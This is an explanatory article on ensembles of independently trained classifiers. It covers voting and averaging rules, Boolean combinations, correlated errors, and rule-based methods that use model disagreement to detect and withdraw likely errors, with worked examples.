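# Combining independently trained models by rules, and using their disagreement to detect errors

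## Background: separate models, combined outputs and error signals

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that perform the same task and have their outputs combined. People build ensembles to improve accuracy, since the combined output is often better than that of any single model, and to detect errors. When two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, so comparing their answers can expose an error even when the correct answer is unknown.

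Independently trained models learn the same task without access to one another. They differ at least in random seed, the number that determines random choices in training such as the starting weights, and often in data, architecture or developer.

Suppose separate teams train three image classifiers, A, B and C, to name the vehicle in a photograph. Given the same unlabelled picture of a large vehicle on a road at dusk, A and B output "truck" and C outputs "bus". At least one classifier must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A and B are both wrong if the vehicle is a bus, and all three are wrong if it is a fire engine.

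### Answering and flagging

Discussions of ensembles often fail to distinguish aggregation rules from error detectors. An aggregation rule turns the three outputs into either one output or an abstention, which means giving no answer or passing the case to a person or another system. Majority voting is one such rule, and here it gives "truck". An error detector attaches a warning to outputs that are likely to be wrong, without changing them. A detector based on disagreement would attach a warning to this picture regardless of the vote's result.

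A group of models can be good for voting but poor for detecting errors, or the reverse. With only two models, a vote can end in a tie that it can't break, but the tie is still a usable warning. A three-way vote might raise accuracy by a percentage point even though A was right about most of the flagged pictures, in which case most of the effort spent checking them is wasted.

Abstention connects combining outputs with detecting errors. In 1992 Xu, Krzyżak and Suen combined several readers of handwritten digits and tested them on US zip codes. One setting got 98.9% of the digits right and 0.9% wrong, and rejected 0.2%. A stricter setting made no errors, but it got 95% right and rejected 5%. It gave up more than four right answers for each wrong one it removed, which is a good trade-off for sorting cheques but perhaps a bad one for sorting postcards.

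### Averaging scores and counting labels

Most classifiers score every label and output the one with the highest score. Averaging combines models by taking the mean of their scores for each label. Suppose A and B each give "truck" 0.55 and "bus" 0.45, while C gives "truck" 0.05 and "bus" 0.95. The mean for "bus" is 0.62, so averaging outputs "bus", whereas a majority vote outputs "truck". Whether averaging is better here depends on how reliable C's 0.95 is. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) point out in *On Combining Classifiers* that a single outlying probability can pull the mean to a wrong decision, and they offer the median as a more robust alternative. In this example, the median gives "truck".

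The same paper shows that the two procedures are closely related. Rounding each model's highest probability up to 1 and the rest down to 0 before averaging gives a majority vote. The rounding discards how close each decision was, so A's 0.55 counts as much as a 0.99 would. Averaging discards how much the models disagreed. A mean of 0.62 can come from three models that all gave 0.62, or from one that gave 0.95 and two that gave 0.45.

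Averaging also requires a 0.9 from one model to mean roughly the same as a 0.9 from another, but the scores of a badly trained network may not behave like probabilities at all. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) had to rescale every model's scores before averaging to get the best results. They used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The constants ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 among their models of similar accuracy. Voting needs only labels, so it works even with a commercial model that returns only an answer.

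In experiments by Kittler and colleagues, the sum rule outperformed the other combination schemes they tested. This rule is equivalent to averaging the models' probabilities when all labels are equally likely beforehand. In their analysis, they attribute the result to the rule's low sensitivity to errors in the individual probabilities.

Writers use the term "rule-based" differently. *Document Image Processing* (2018) applies it to the sum rule as well as majority voting, whereas others reserve it for explicit rules over labels. Grouping combination procedures by the input they need is more useful. *Document Image Processing* distinguishes classifiers that output a single label, a ranked list of labels, or a ranked list with scores.

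### Disagreement on labels, meaning and probabilities

Disagreement on labels is the simplest kind. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, put it next to the error rate. For models f and g, an input x and its correct label y:

err(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y)

d(f, g) = P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

Estimating the disagreement rate d(f, g) requires only unlabelled inputs, because its definition, unlike that of the error rate err(f), does not include the correct label y. When two classifiers disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so err(f) + err(g) is at least d(f, g). For example, if they differ on 10% of pictures, their error rates add up to at least 10%. Low disagreement does not guarantee low error, however, because two models can give the same wrong answer on every input.

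Language models answer in free text, so comparing their answers as if they were labels is unreliable. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings but the same answer. To find disagreements in meaning, a person or a program first groups the answers that mean the same thing, and answers in different groups count as disagreeing. The grouping can be wrong. Some questions also have several correct answers, and for these even a real difference in meaning does not prove an error.

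Two classifiers can output the same label and still disagree on the probabilities. Suppose "truck" and "bus" are the only options, and one classifier gives "truck" 0.95 while the other gives it 0.52. Both output "truck". A common measure of their disagreement is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which here is 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Entropy measures how spread out one distribution is. It is defined as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the labels, and measured in bits. A probability of 1 on one label gives 0 bits, and an even split between two labels gives 1 bit. In the running example, A's entropy is 0.99 bits and C's is 0.29, so the picture could have been marked as doubtful from A's scores alone. A detector that uses only the model being checked is called a single-model baseline, and disagreement has to detect errors better than this baseline to justify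 running extra models. Entropy can also miss errors made with high confidence, as it would for C if the vehicle is a truck.

### Scoring an error detector

Suppose A labels 100 pictures and gets 20 wrong, and the detector flags A's label whenever B or C outputs a different one. The counts might look like this:

| | Flagged: B or C differs | Not flagged: all three agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
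| A is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A is right | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that mark real errors, 15 of 25 or 60%. Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, 15 of 20 or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the detector flags, 10 of 80 or 12.5%. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. If it abstains on every flagged picture, coverage is 75%, and the error rate on the pictures it answers drops from 20% to 5 of 75, or just under 7%.

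AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong output as more suspect than a random correct one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The yes-or-no flag in the table scores 0.81. AUROC is most useful for graded scores such as entropy, because it measures the quality of the whole ranking without requiring a threshold.

The AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector that works well on a weak model can raise mostly false alarms on a strong one, even with the same AUROC. If A were wrong on only 2 pictures in 100, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, the AUROC would still be 0.81, but precision would fall to about 11%, so roughly eight in nine flags would be false alarms.

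The five unflagged errors differ from the other fifteen because B and C output the same wrong label as A on those pictures. No measure of label disagreement among these three models will find these shared errors. The number of shared errors depends on how independent the models' errors are, a question that dates back to the beginning of voting theory.

### A short history of combining classifiers

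Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, states that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters join if each is better than chance and their errors are independent. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, applied this reasoning to neural networks and proposed using ensembles of similar networks to reduce the error that remains after tuning one network. Their best-known result is that if the networks' average error rate on a given input is below 50% and they err independently, the ensemble's expected error on that input falls to zero as the number of networks goes to infinity. With a 30% error rate, a majority of three networks is wrong 21.6% of the time, and a majority of 21 is wrong only 2.6% of the time.

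Both conditions matter. On an input that most networks get wrong, a larger ensemble is more likely to be wrong. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (Opitz and Maclin, 1999) says that independence assumptions "rarely hold in practice".

In 1995, Krogh and Vedelsby showed that when models predict numbers, the squared error of their mean prediction equals their average squared error minus their average squared distance from that mean. If the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14, their average squared error is 10 and their average squared distance from the mean prediction of 11 is 9, so the squared error of the mean prediction is 1. For a given average error among the individual models, more disagreement therefore makes the mean prediction more accurate.

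Researchers therefore looked for ways to make models differ. Bagging trains each model on a random resample of the same data. Boosting trains models in sequence and gives later ones more of the examples that earlier ones got wrong, so the models are not trained independently. Opitz and Maclin compared these methods on 23 data sets and found that ensembles of networks differing only in their starting weights often did as well as bagged ensembles. By the end of the decade, according to the review *Multiple Classifier Combination* (2002), the field had shifted from competition between approaches to their combination.

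Co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, uses disagreement to train models. Two classifiers label unlabelled examples for each other and then retrain on those labels. Wang and Zhou explain that the two must keep disagreeing, because otherwise each learns no more from the other's labels than it would from its own. Training on each other's labels also means that the classifiers are no longer independent.

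### Why separate training does not make errors independent

Error correlation is the degree to which two models err on the same inputs, beyond what their error rates alone would produce. If models A and B are each wrong on 20 pictures in 100, both would be wrong on about 4 if their errors were independent. If both are actually wrong on 12, their errors are strongly correlated. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) defines error correlation as the correlation between two right-or-wrong indicators. Error consistency is a closely related measure, which *LAION-C* (2025) describes as agreement in being right or wrong, beyond chance and relative to the maximum possible.

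Models that have nothing in common except the task still make correlated errors if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose half of all pictures are easy and no model misses them, while each model misses a random 40% of the hard half. Every model then has an error rate of 20%. Two models err together on 16% of the hard half, which is 8% of all pictures and twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

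In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five image-classifier architectures on one public collection of magnified photographs of skin lesions. All five models misclassified the same 823 images. When they shuffled each model's errors at random across the images 100,000 times, typically only 0 to 3 images were misclassified by all five. On a sample of the 823 images, 29.6% of experienced dermatologists' diagnoses matched the reference label, compared with 66.2% on images that every model had classified correctly. Some of the pictures were blurred. Image difficulty probably explains much of the overlap in the models' errors, but the models also shared their training data, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

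Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured how independent two models' errors are when the models differ in various ways. Using ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they paired one base classifier with others of similar accuracy, between 74% and 78%, and counted the images that exactly one of the two got right. If the errors were independent, this would be about 36% of the images. It was 8.5% when the models differed only in random initialisation, and not much higher, 10% to 15%, when they differed in architecture. The largest figure, 23%, came from a model with both different training data and a different training objective. Averaging the base model with its reinitialised copy gave 77.3% accuracy, while averaging it with the most different model gave 83.4%.

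Models that differ only in architecture can still share many errors. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten kinds of model on a single hyperspectral scene, an image that records about 200 wavelengths for every pixel. In one run, all ten missed the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels, and every model missed 1,156 of those under all five seeds. If ten models each missed a fifth of the pixels and their errors were independent, all ten would miss a given pixel about once in ten million. On the 1,779 pixels, 83% of the wrong predictions were the same confusion, one land-cover class taken for another, which makes disagreement less useful for detecting these errors.

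That last figure matters because error correlation doesn't depend on which wrong answer a model gives. If A outputs "bus" and B outputs "tram" for a truck, both are wrong, but their disagreement still triggers the detector. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

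Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In the same study, sharing a company was associated with an increase in shared errors of only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, so most of the excess was also present between models from different companies. More accurate pairs had more errors in common, even after controlling for company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that harder questions explain little of it.

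Shared errors seem to be an even bigger problem in forecasting, though I would discount the evidence somewhat. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events.

Part of the correlation between errors reflects the unpredictability of the events. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both will show the same large error. The pattern of errors also suggests that some answers had leaked into the training data.

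In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) measured correlations of this kind among 17 models that answer questions about images. Errors correlated at 0.67 within a family of related models and at 0.53 between families. By a standard measure of how many separate directions the errors vary in, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

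## Votes, vetoes and other Boolean rules

The simplest aggregation rules combine models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Under the AND rule, the combined answer is yes only if every model answers yes, so each model has a veto. Under the OR rule, one yes is enough. A k-of-n rule requires at least k yes answers from n models. OR is the case k = 1, AND is the case k = n, and majority voting sets k to the smallest whole number above n/2. These rules are all Boolean, meaning they use only the yes-or-no answers and ignore any scores behind them.

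Two rates describe such a rule. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of positive inputs (those whose correct answer is yes) that get a yes. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative inputs that get a yes.

### Detection and false alarms when errors are independent

Suppose the models err independently within each class. Given the correct answer, one model's output then carries no information about another's, and the probabilities multiply. If model i has detection rate dᵢ, the combined detection rate D is:

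AND: D = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

OR: D = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ)

k of n, for equal models: D = Σ C(n, j) dʲ (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j models out of n. Replacing the models' detection rates with their false-alarm rates gives the combined false-alarm rate.

Suppose three classifiers err independently, and each detects 90% of positives and raises false alarms on 10% of negatives. All three detect a given positive with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. Exactly two detect it with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%, so the two-of-three rule detects 97.2% of positives.

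| Rule | Detection | False alarms | Precision if 1% of inputs are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| AND | 72.9% | 0.1% | 88% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 26% |
| OR | 99.9% | 27.1% | 4% |

A two-of-three vote has lower false-alarm and miss rates than a single classifier, while AND and OR each lower one rate but raise the other. In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) apply the same formulas to medical tests and conclude that AND suits rare conditions, where most mistakes are false alarms, and OR suits common ones, where most mistakes are misses.

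AND can also save computation, because once one model outputs no, the remaining models don't need to run. If 1% of inputs are positive, the second classifier in the example runs on only 10.8% of inputs and the third on 1.8%. This averages 1.13 runs per input instead of 3, with the same results.

### What correlated errors do to these rates

Suppose that on a random half of inputs the three classifiers always give the same answer, right or wrong, and that on the other half they err independently. Each still has 90% detection and 10% false alarms, but every combined rate moves halfway back to that of a single classifier. Two-of-three now detects 93.6% with 6.4% false alarms, and OR detects 95% with 19%. AND worsens most, because its main advantage was a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which rises to about 5%.

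The same effect appears in models from four chemical and pharmaceutical companies. In *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, Rodríguez-Belenguer, Amberg and colleagues (2025) had each company train a model on its own confidential data to predict whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria. They then tested the four models on 2,442 compounds that none had trained on. The OR rule flagged fewer compounds than it would have if the models were independent. It detected 94% of the mutagenic compounds with a false-alarm rate of 64%, compared with 99% and 78% under independence. The majority rule, which required three of the four models to flag a compound, flagged more than expected. It detected 70% with a false-alarm rate of 19%, compared with 53% and 7% under independence. The majority rule still beat the best single model on the study's overall measure of quality,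 though only by 0.51 to 0.47.

Without an assumption about dependence between the classifiers, their individual rates only set limits on the combined rule's rates. By the inequalities that Böttcher and colleagues use, AND could detect between 70% and 90% of positives in the three-classifier example, and OR's false-alarm rate could be between 10% and 30%.

Knowing how strongly each pair of models is correlated can still leave a wide range of possible error rates for their majority vote. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and each pair is wrong together on 5%. If all three pairs share the same 5%, the majority vote is wrong on 5% of inputs. If each pair has its own 5%, on which the third model is right, the vote is wrong on 15% and is worse than any of its members. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews theoretical work that reaches this conclusion in general.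 However, the lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) show that a majority vote never has more than twice the average error rate of its members.

Dependence between the models' errors can also help. If the three models were each wrong on a different 10% of inputs, the majority vote would never be wrong. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, found the largest gains when all pairs had the same negative dependence, meaning that they erred together less often than by chance. Separately trained models usually err together more often than by chance, so negative dependence is more a goal for ensemble designers than something to expect.

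Adding models doesn't remove the problem. According to *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013), a large group of classifiers with pairwise correlation λ behaves roughly like 1/λ independent ones, so a correlation of 0.1 makes any number of models worth about ten. The derivation is admittedly rough. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, reach an exact limit in a more specific model. Each voter's answer depends on a hidden score that is partly common to all voters and partly its own, and ρ is the common share of the variance. If each voter is right with probability p, the error rate of an infinitely large majority vote is

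Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 3.5%. Three independent voters do better than that, at 2.8%.

Li and Hai also show that a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence than a split vote. Suppose the three classifiers detect positives independently but raise all their false alarms together. A unanimous yes then occurs on 72.9% of positives and 10% of negatives. A two-to-one yes occurs on 24.3% of positives and no negatives, so it proves the case is positive. No k-of-n rule can use this, because any such rule that accepts two votes also accepts three.

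### Finding the best Boolean rule

Three yes-or-no classifiers can produce eight joint outcomes. A Boolean rule assigns yes or no to each outcome, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. For n classifiers there are 2^(2ⁿ) rules, which is 65,536 for four classifiers and over four billion for five.

Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, show how to find the best rules without searching through them all:

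1. Run the classifiers on labelled examples and count how often each joint outcome occurs among positives and among negatives.
2. Divide the share of positives with that outcome by the share of negatives with it. This is the outcome's likelihood ratio.
3. Sort the outcomes from the highest ratio to the lowest.
4. Answer yes to the top outcome only, then to the top two, and so on down the list.

Each step down the list adds one outcome's share of the positives to the detection rate and its share of the negatives to the false-alarm rate. Plotting detection against false alarms gives a trade-off curve, known as an ROC curve, through at most 2ⁿ + 1 rules. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933), no other rule based on the same answers detects more at the same false-alarm rate, because the outcomes that add the most detections per false alarm come first. If the false-alarm limit is reached partway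 through an outcome, the rule answers yes to a random fraction of the inputs with that outcome.

One of the paper's examples has two classifiers:

| Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 37.5% | 10% | 3.75 |
| yes | yes | 32.5% | 10% | 3.25 |
| no | no | 20% | 50% | 0.40 |
| no | yes | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

Accepting only the top row detects 37.5% of positives with a 10% false alarm rate. AND accepts only the second row, so it detects 32.5% at the same false alarm rate. Classifier 2 alone is slightly better than chance, with 42.5% detection and 40% false alarms, but once classifier 1's answer is known, a yes from classifier 2 is evidence against a positive. A weighted vote can represent this only if it allows negative weights.

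For equal and independent classifiers the procedure reduces to counting votes. With k yes answers out of n, the likelihood ratio is

(d/f)ᵏ × ((1 − d)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where d is each classifier's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. The ratio depends only on k, and it rises with k whenever d is greater than f. Sorting by likelihood ratio is therefore the same as sorting by number of votes, and every cut-off is a k-of-n rule. In the 90% and 10% example, each yes multiplies the ratio by 9 and each no divides it by 9. Three yeses give 729, two give 9, one gives 1/9 and none gives 1/729.

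The k that makes the fewest mistakes depends on how common positives are. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a majority vote is best when both classes are equally common and each classifier is equally accurate on both. If only 1% of inputs are positive, the odds against a positive are 99 to 1 before any votes, and only the ratio of 729 is large enough to overturn them. The AND rule then errs on 0.37% of inputs, while the majority vote errs on 2.8%, more than the 1% from always answering no. Li and Hai show that k should also be higher when false acceptances are more serious than false rejections.

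When independent classifiers differ in quality, the best rule may be less obvious. Böttcher and colleagues evaluated all 256 Boolean rules for combining three Covid antigen tests, assuming the tests were independent. One of the best rules was to count a person as positive if the Siemens test was positive or both of the others were. This rule detects 84.6% of infections with a false-alarm rate of 0.003%, while a majority vote detects 79.1% with the same false-alarm rate. The result depends heavily on the Siemens test's estimated false-alarm rate of zero, which could be as high as 2% according to its confidence interval.

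Barreno and colleagues combined five standard classifiers on four public data sets, one about income and three about thyroid disease. The combined curve lay above every individual classifier's curve, on test data as well as training data. They didn't compare it with a majority vote, so the experiments show that combining helped, but not how much of the gain came from finding the optimal rule.

The optimality guarantee applies only if the estimated outcome frequencies are right. Five classifiers have 32 joint outcomes, which a thousand labelled examples can cover reasonably well, although rare outcomes may never appear. Barreno and colleagues treated an outcome seen only among positives as having a nearly infinite ratio, which worked better than the usual correction of adding one to every count. They say it is uncertain how robust the method is to estimation errors. Computation for 20 classifiers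 took under a minute, but labelled data would become a limit long before computing time did. Twenty classifiers have over a million joint outcomes, and the largest of the four data sets had only about 30,000 training examples.

Enough data doesn't guarantee a good rule either. Rodríguez-Belenguer and colleagues also trained three standard machine-learning methods to combine the outputs of the four companies' models, using the 2,442 test compounds. All three had exactly the same detection and false-alarm rates as the best single model, and did worse than the majority vote. This is odd, because four models have only 16 possible combinations of outputs, and the majority vote was one of the rules the methods could have learned.

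### Choosing thresholds and rules together

Many classifiers output a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which it counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold raises both detection and false alarms. A model's best threshold in a combination may differ from its best threshold alone. Under AND, for example, each model can use a lower threshold than it would alone, because the others will veto many of its false alarms.

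In *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics*, Tao and Veldhuis choose the thresholds jointly for systems that verify a person's identity. For a given overall false-alarm rate, they look for the thresholds that maximise the combined detection rate, which they calculate by multiplying the individual rates as if the systems were independent. If the rates are accurate, the result can't be worse than the best single system, because the search can remove the others from the decision. Under AND, it removes a system by setting its threshold so low that the system always answers yes.

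Iterative Boolean combination drops the independence assumption. Khreich, Granger and colleagues (2010), in *Iterative Boolean combination of classifiers in the ROC space*, start with two models and try pairs of their thresholds with every Boolean function, not just AND and OR. They measure each combination's detection and false-alarm rates on labelled data instead of calculating them from the single models' rates, so the measured rates already reflect any correlation between the models. The method keeps only the combinations on the outer edge of the trade-off curve and combines those with the next model. Because it adds models one at a time, its running time grows in proportion to their number. However, it may discard a combination that would have become useful later, so it lacks the guarantee of the full likelihood-ratio ordering.

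Khreich and colleagues tested the method on detecting intrusions from sequences of operating-system calls. It performed significantly better than AND and OR combinations, especially when training data were scarce and unbalanced. In apparent contrast, Tao and Veldhuis found that thresholds chosen by assuming independence were often better than those chosen from the joint distribution of scores, which overfitted the training data. Their systems mostly used different kinds of evidence, such as a face and a voice, whereas the intrusion detectors all used the same sequences. Wrongly assuming independence probably does less harm when the sources of evidence are different.

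### Voting compared with averaging

Suppose three classifiers give an input the logits 3, 3 and −7. A logit is a raw score z that converts to a probability by p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a positive logit means yes. The probabilities are 0.953, 0.953 and 0.001. A majority vote gives yes. Averaging the probabilities also gives yes, at 0.64, but averaging the logits gives no, at −0.33.

The mean logit gives a different answer because adding logits multiplies the odds. The first two classifiers each give odds of about 20 to 1 in favour, or 400 to 1 together, while the third gives odds of 1,100 to 1 against. Multiplying the odds is correct if the classes are equally common, the classifiers use independent evidence, and all three are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right. If the third classifier is overconfident, its logit of −7 should not outweigh two opposing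 votes. Averaging probabilities is a compromise that keeps some information about confidence but prevents any one of the three models from moving the mean by more than a third.

Voting discards the classifiers' scores, and the effect of this depends on the kind of errors in those scores. Kittler and Alkoot (2003), in *Sum versus vote fusion in multiple classifier systems*, analysed two-class problems with equally good classifiers whose scores have independent errors. When the errors follow a normal distribution, summing the scores always beats voting. When very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, voting may do better, because an extreme score counts as only one vote. Alkoot and Kittler, in *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors*, found that adding a weaker classifier made voting worse but did not affect summing.

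Voting is also the safer choice when scores from different models aren't comparable. *CALM-AH* (2026), a system that detects hesitancy in videos, combines 15 predictions from different families of classifiers. It gives each classifier its own threshold and takes a weighted vote. The alternative is to rescale the scores before averaging, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did, but this can change the answer. Dividing all three logits in the example by 5 to correct for overconfidence would lower the mean probability from 0.64 to just under 0.50 and change the answer from yes to no. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that this can happen whenever rescaling comes before averaging. Rescaling the averaged probabilities afterwards leaves the answer unchanged.

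Recent experiments suggest that the way of averaging matters too. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined separate audio and video models on CREMA-D, a collection of clips of actors expressing emotions. Averaging logits was the most accurate method at every ensemble size from two to eight, and averaging uncalibrated probabilities was the least accurate. Calibrating each model before averaging closed part of the gap. The advantage may not be general, since in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022), different ways of combining two models had very similar accuracy on inputs like those in training.

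Voting and averaging each do better in some of Tao and Veldhuis's tests. On one pair of face-recognition systems, OR with well-chosen thresholds beat adding normalised scores, while on one pair of face and speech systems, adding scores was better. In the examples they show, including the summed score in the OR rule as an additional system did better than either method. I expect averaging to win for similar, well-calibrated models, but the evidence doesn't support a universal ranking. *Transformer-Based Active Learning for Data-Efficient Vaccine Epitope Selection in PRRS* (2026) sensibly treats the choice between majority, mean and confidence-weighted voting as a setting to tune.

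### More than two classes

With many possible labels, the most common answer may have less than half the votes. If five classifiers output "truck", "truck", "bus", "tram" and "van", "truck" wins under plurality voting, which picks the label with the most votes. A strict majority rule requires more than half the votes, in this case three, so it would abstain. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) defines majority voting in this stricter way. Papers often use "majority vote" for both rules, although the rules can differ greatly in coverage.

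Answering only when all classifiers agree, and abstaining otherwise, is the many-class version of a veto. Suppose three independent classifiers are each right on 80% of inputs and spread their errors evenly over nine wrong labels. All three agree on 51% of inputs, and about one in 5,000 of those answers is wrong. Requiring two matching labels instead raises coverage to 91%, with an error rate of 1.4% on the answered inputs. With only two classes, unanimity would have about the same coverage as with ten, but 1.5% of the answers would be wrong, because two wrong classifiers would always give the same wrong label.

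Having many labels helps real classifiers less, because their errors are neither independent nor evenly spread across the labels. In most of the errors that Faghih and colleagues' ten land-cover models shared, the models gave the same wrong label, so a unanimity rule would have accepted many of these errors.

Voting also needs a rule for ties, and the choice can change the error rates considerably. With four yes-or-no classifiers, counting a two-two tie as yes turns the majority vote into a two-of-four rule, and counting it as no turns it into a three-of-four rule. If the classifiers are independent and each has 90% detection and 10% false alarms, the two-of-four rule gives 99.6% detection and 5.2% false alarms, while the three-of-four rule gives 94.8% and 0.4%. The vaccine study counts ties as positive, and the four companies' majority rule counts them as negative. Two other options are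 to abstain on ties, which passes the hardest cases to a person, or to compare the tied labels' mean scores, which recovers some of the information that voting discards.

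## Learned rules that predict when a model is wrong

Some disagreements between models are much better evidence of an error than others, but a vote counts them all equally. Suppose that when classifier A predicts "truck", it is wrong 60% of the time if classifier B predicts "bus", but only 10% of the time if B predicts "van". A detector that flags every disagreement treats these cases alike, whereas error-detection rules can distinguish them. A program learns these rules from labelled examples by finding which cues accompany errors, separately for each model and class. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which later papers call EDCR, for error detection and correction rules.

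### From cues to rules

A cue is a yes-or-no fact about an input, such as "the picture is dark" or "B outputs 'bus'". The method has four steps:

1. Choose candidate cues. People do this by hand, using knowledge of the task or the outputs of other models.
2. Learn which cues accompany errors. Run the model on labelled examples and, for each class it outputs, count the wrong and right predictions on which each cue fires. Keep the cues that catch many errors and few right predictions.
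3. Withdraw flagged predictions. If the model outputs the class for a new input and any of the kept cues fires, change the label to "unknown".
4. Relabel where possible. Correction rules give some of the withdrawn inputs a new class, depending on the original label and the cue that fired.

A learned detection rule for A's "truck" might look like this, with the arrow meaning "if":

error(x) ← A(x) = truck and (B(x) = bus or dark(x))

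The first cue is a disagreement written as a readable rule, so someone who checks the flag can see which model disagreed and on which labels. The rule leaves out B's "van" because that disagreement rarely meant A was wrong. The second cue doesn't depend on any model, so it can flag a dark picture even when A, B and C all give it the same wrong label.

Unlike a plain disagreement flag, these rules require labelled examples. The cues can also be wrong. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that a model used to trigger corrections makes its own errors. Because the rules join cues with "or", they can't use a cue that matters only in combination with another, unless the designer supplies that combination as a candidate.

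### When withdrawing predictions helps

In this setting, precision and recall describe the model's predictions of one class, not the detector's flags. Withdrawing predictions can raise precision, but it can never raise recall. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, prove exactly how much each one changes. Let P be the precision and R the recall before the rule, s the share of the model's predictions of the class on which the cue fires, and q the share of those flagged predictions that are wrong. Then:

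change in precision = s/(1 − s) × (q − (1 − P))

loss of recall = (1 − q) × s × R/P

Both formulas come from counting predictions. Out of N predictions, the rule withdraws sN, of which (1 − q)sN were right. That leaves (1 − s)N predictions, of which PN − (1 − q)sN are right. Dividing the number of right predictions left by the total left gives the new precision. Xi and colleagues had already derived equivalent formulas, but the newer proof makes clear that the formulas don't require the cue to be independent of the model's errors.

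Precision rises if and only if q > 1 − P, meaning that the flagged predictions are wrong more often than the model's predictions of that class in general.

Suppose A labels 100 pictures "truck" and is wrong on 20 of them, and the data contain 100 real trucks. Precision and recall are both 0.80. A cue fires on 20 of the 100 predictions, of which 12 are wrong, so s = 0.2 and q = 0.6. Discarding those 20 predictions raises precision by 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.10, to 0.90, and lowers recall by 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08, to 0.72. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays at 0.80, so whether the rule is worth using depends on whether a false "truck" is worse than a missed one.

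The condition is easy to meet when the model is already accurate. If 95% of A's "truck" predictions were correct, a cue with q = 0.1 would raise precision even though it would withdraw nine correct predictions for every wrong one.

### Choosing cues under a limit on lost recall

Xi and colleagues therefore let the user set ε, the most that a rule may reduce recall. With 100 real trucks and ε = 0.10, the rule may withdraw at most 10 correct predictions. Within that limit, the learner adds one cue at a time to catch as many errors as possible.

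Suppose there are three candidate cues. "B outputs 'bus'" fires on 12 errors and 8 right predictions. The learner takes it first because it catches the most errors. "C outputs 'bus'" fires on 10 errors, but the first cue has already caught 9 of them, and adding it would withdraw three more right predictions, which would exceed the limit. "The picture is dark" adds four errors and only two right predictions, which stays within the limit, so the learner accepts it. The finished rule withdraws 16 errors and 10 right predictions. Precision rises to 70 out of 74, or about 0.95, and recall falls to 0.70.

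The second cue added little because the errors it caught overlapped with those the first cue caught. The more cues a rule already has, the fewer new errors another cue can catch, a property mathematicians call submodularity. The number of right predictions withdrawn is also submodular. Finding the best set of cues could require checking every combination, but for submodular quantities the one-at-a-time method has a proven bound on how far its choice can fall short of the best set. The method's running time grows at most with the square of the number of cues.

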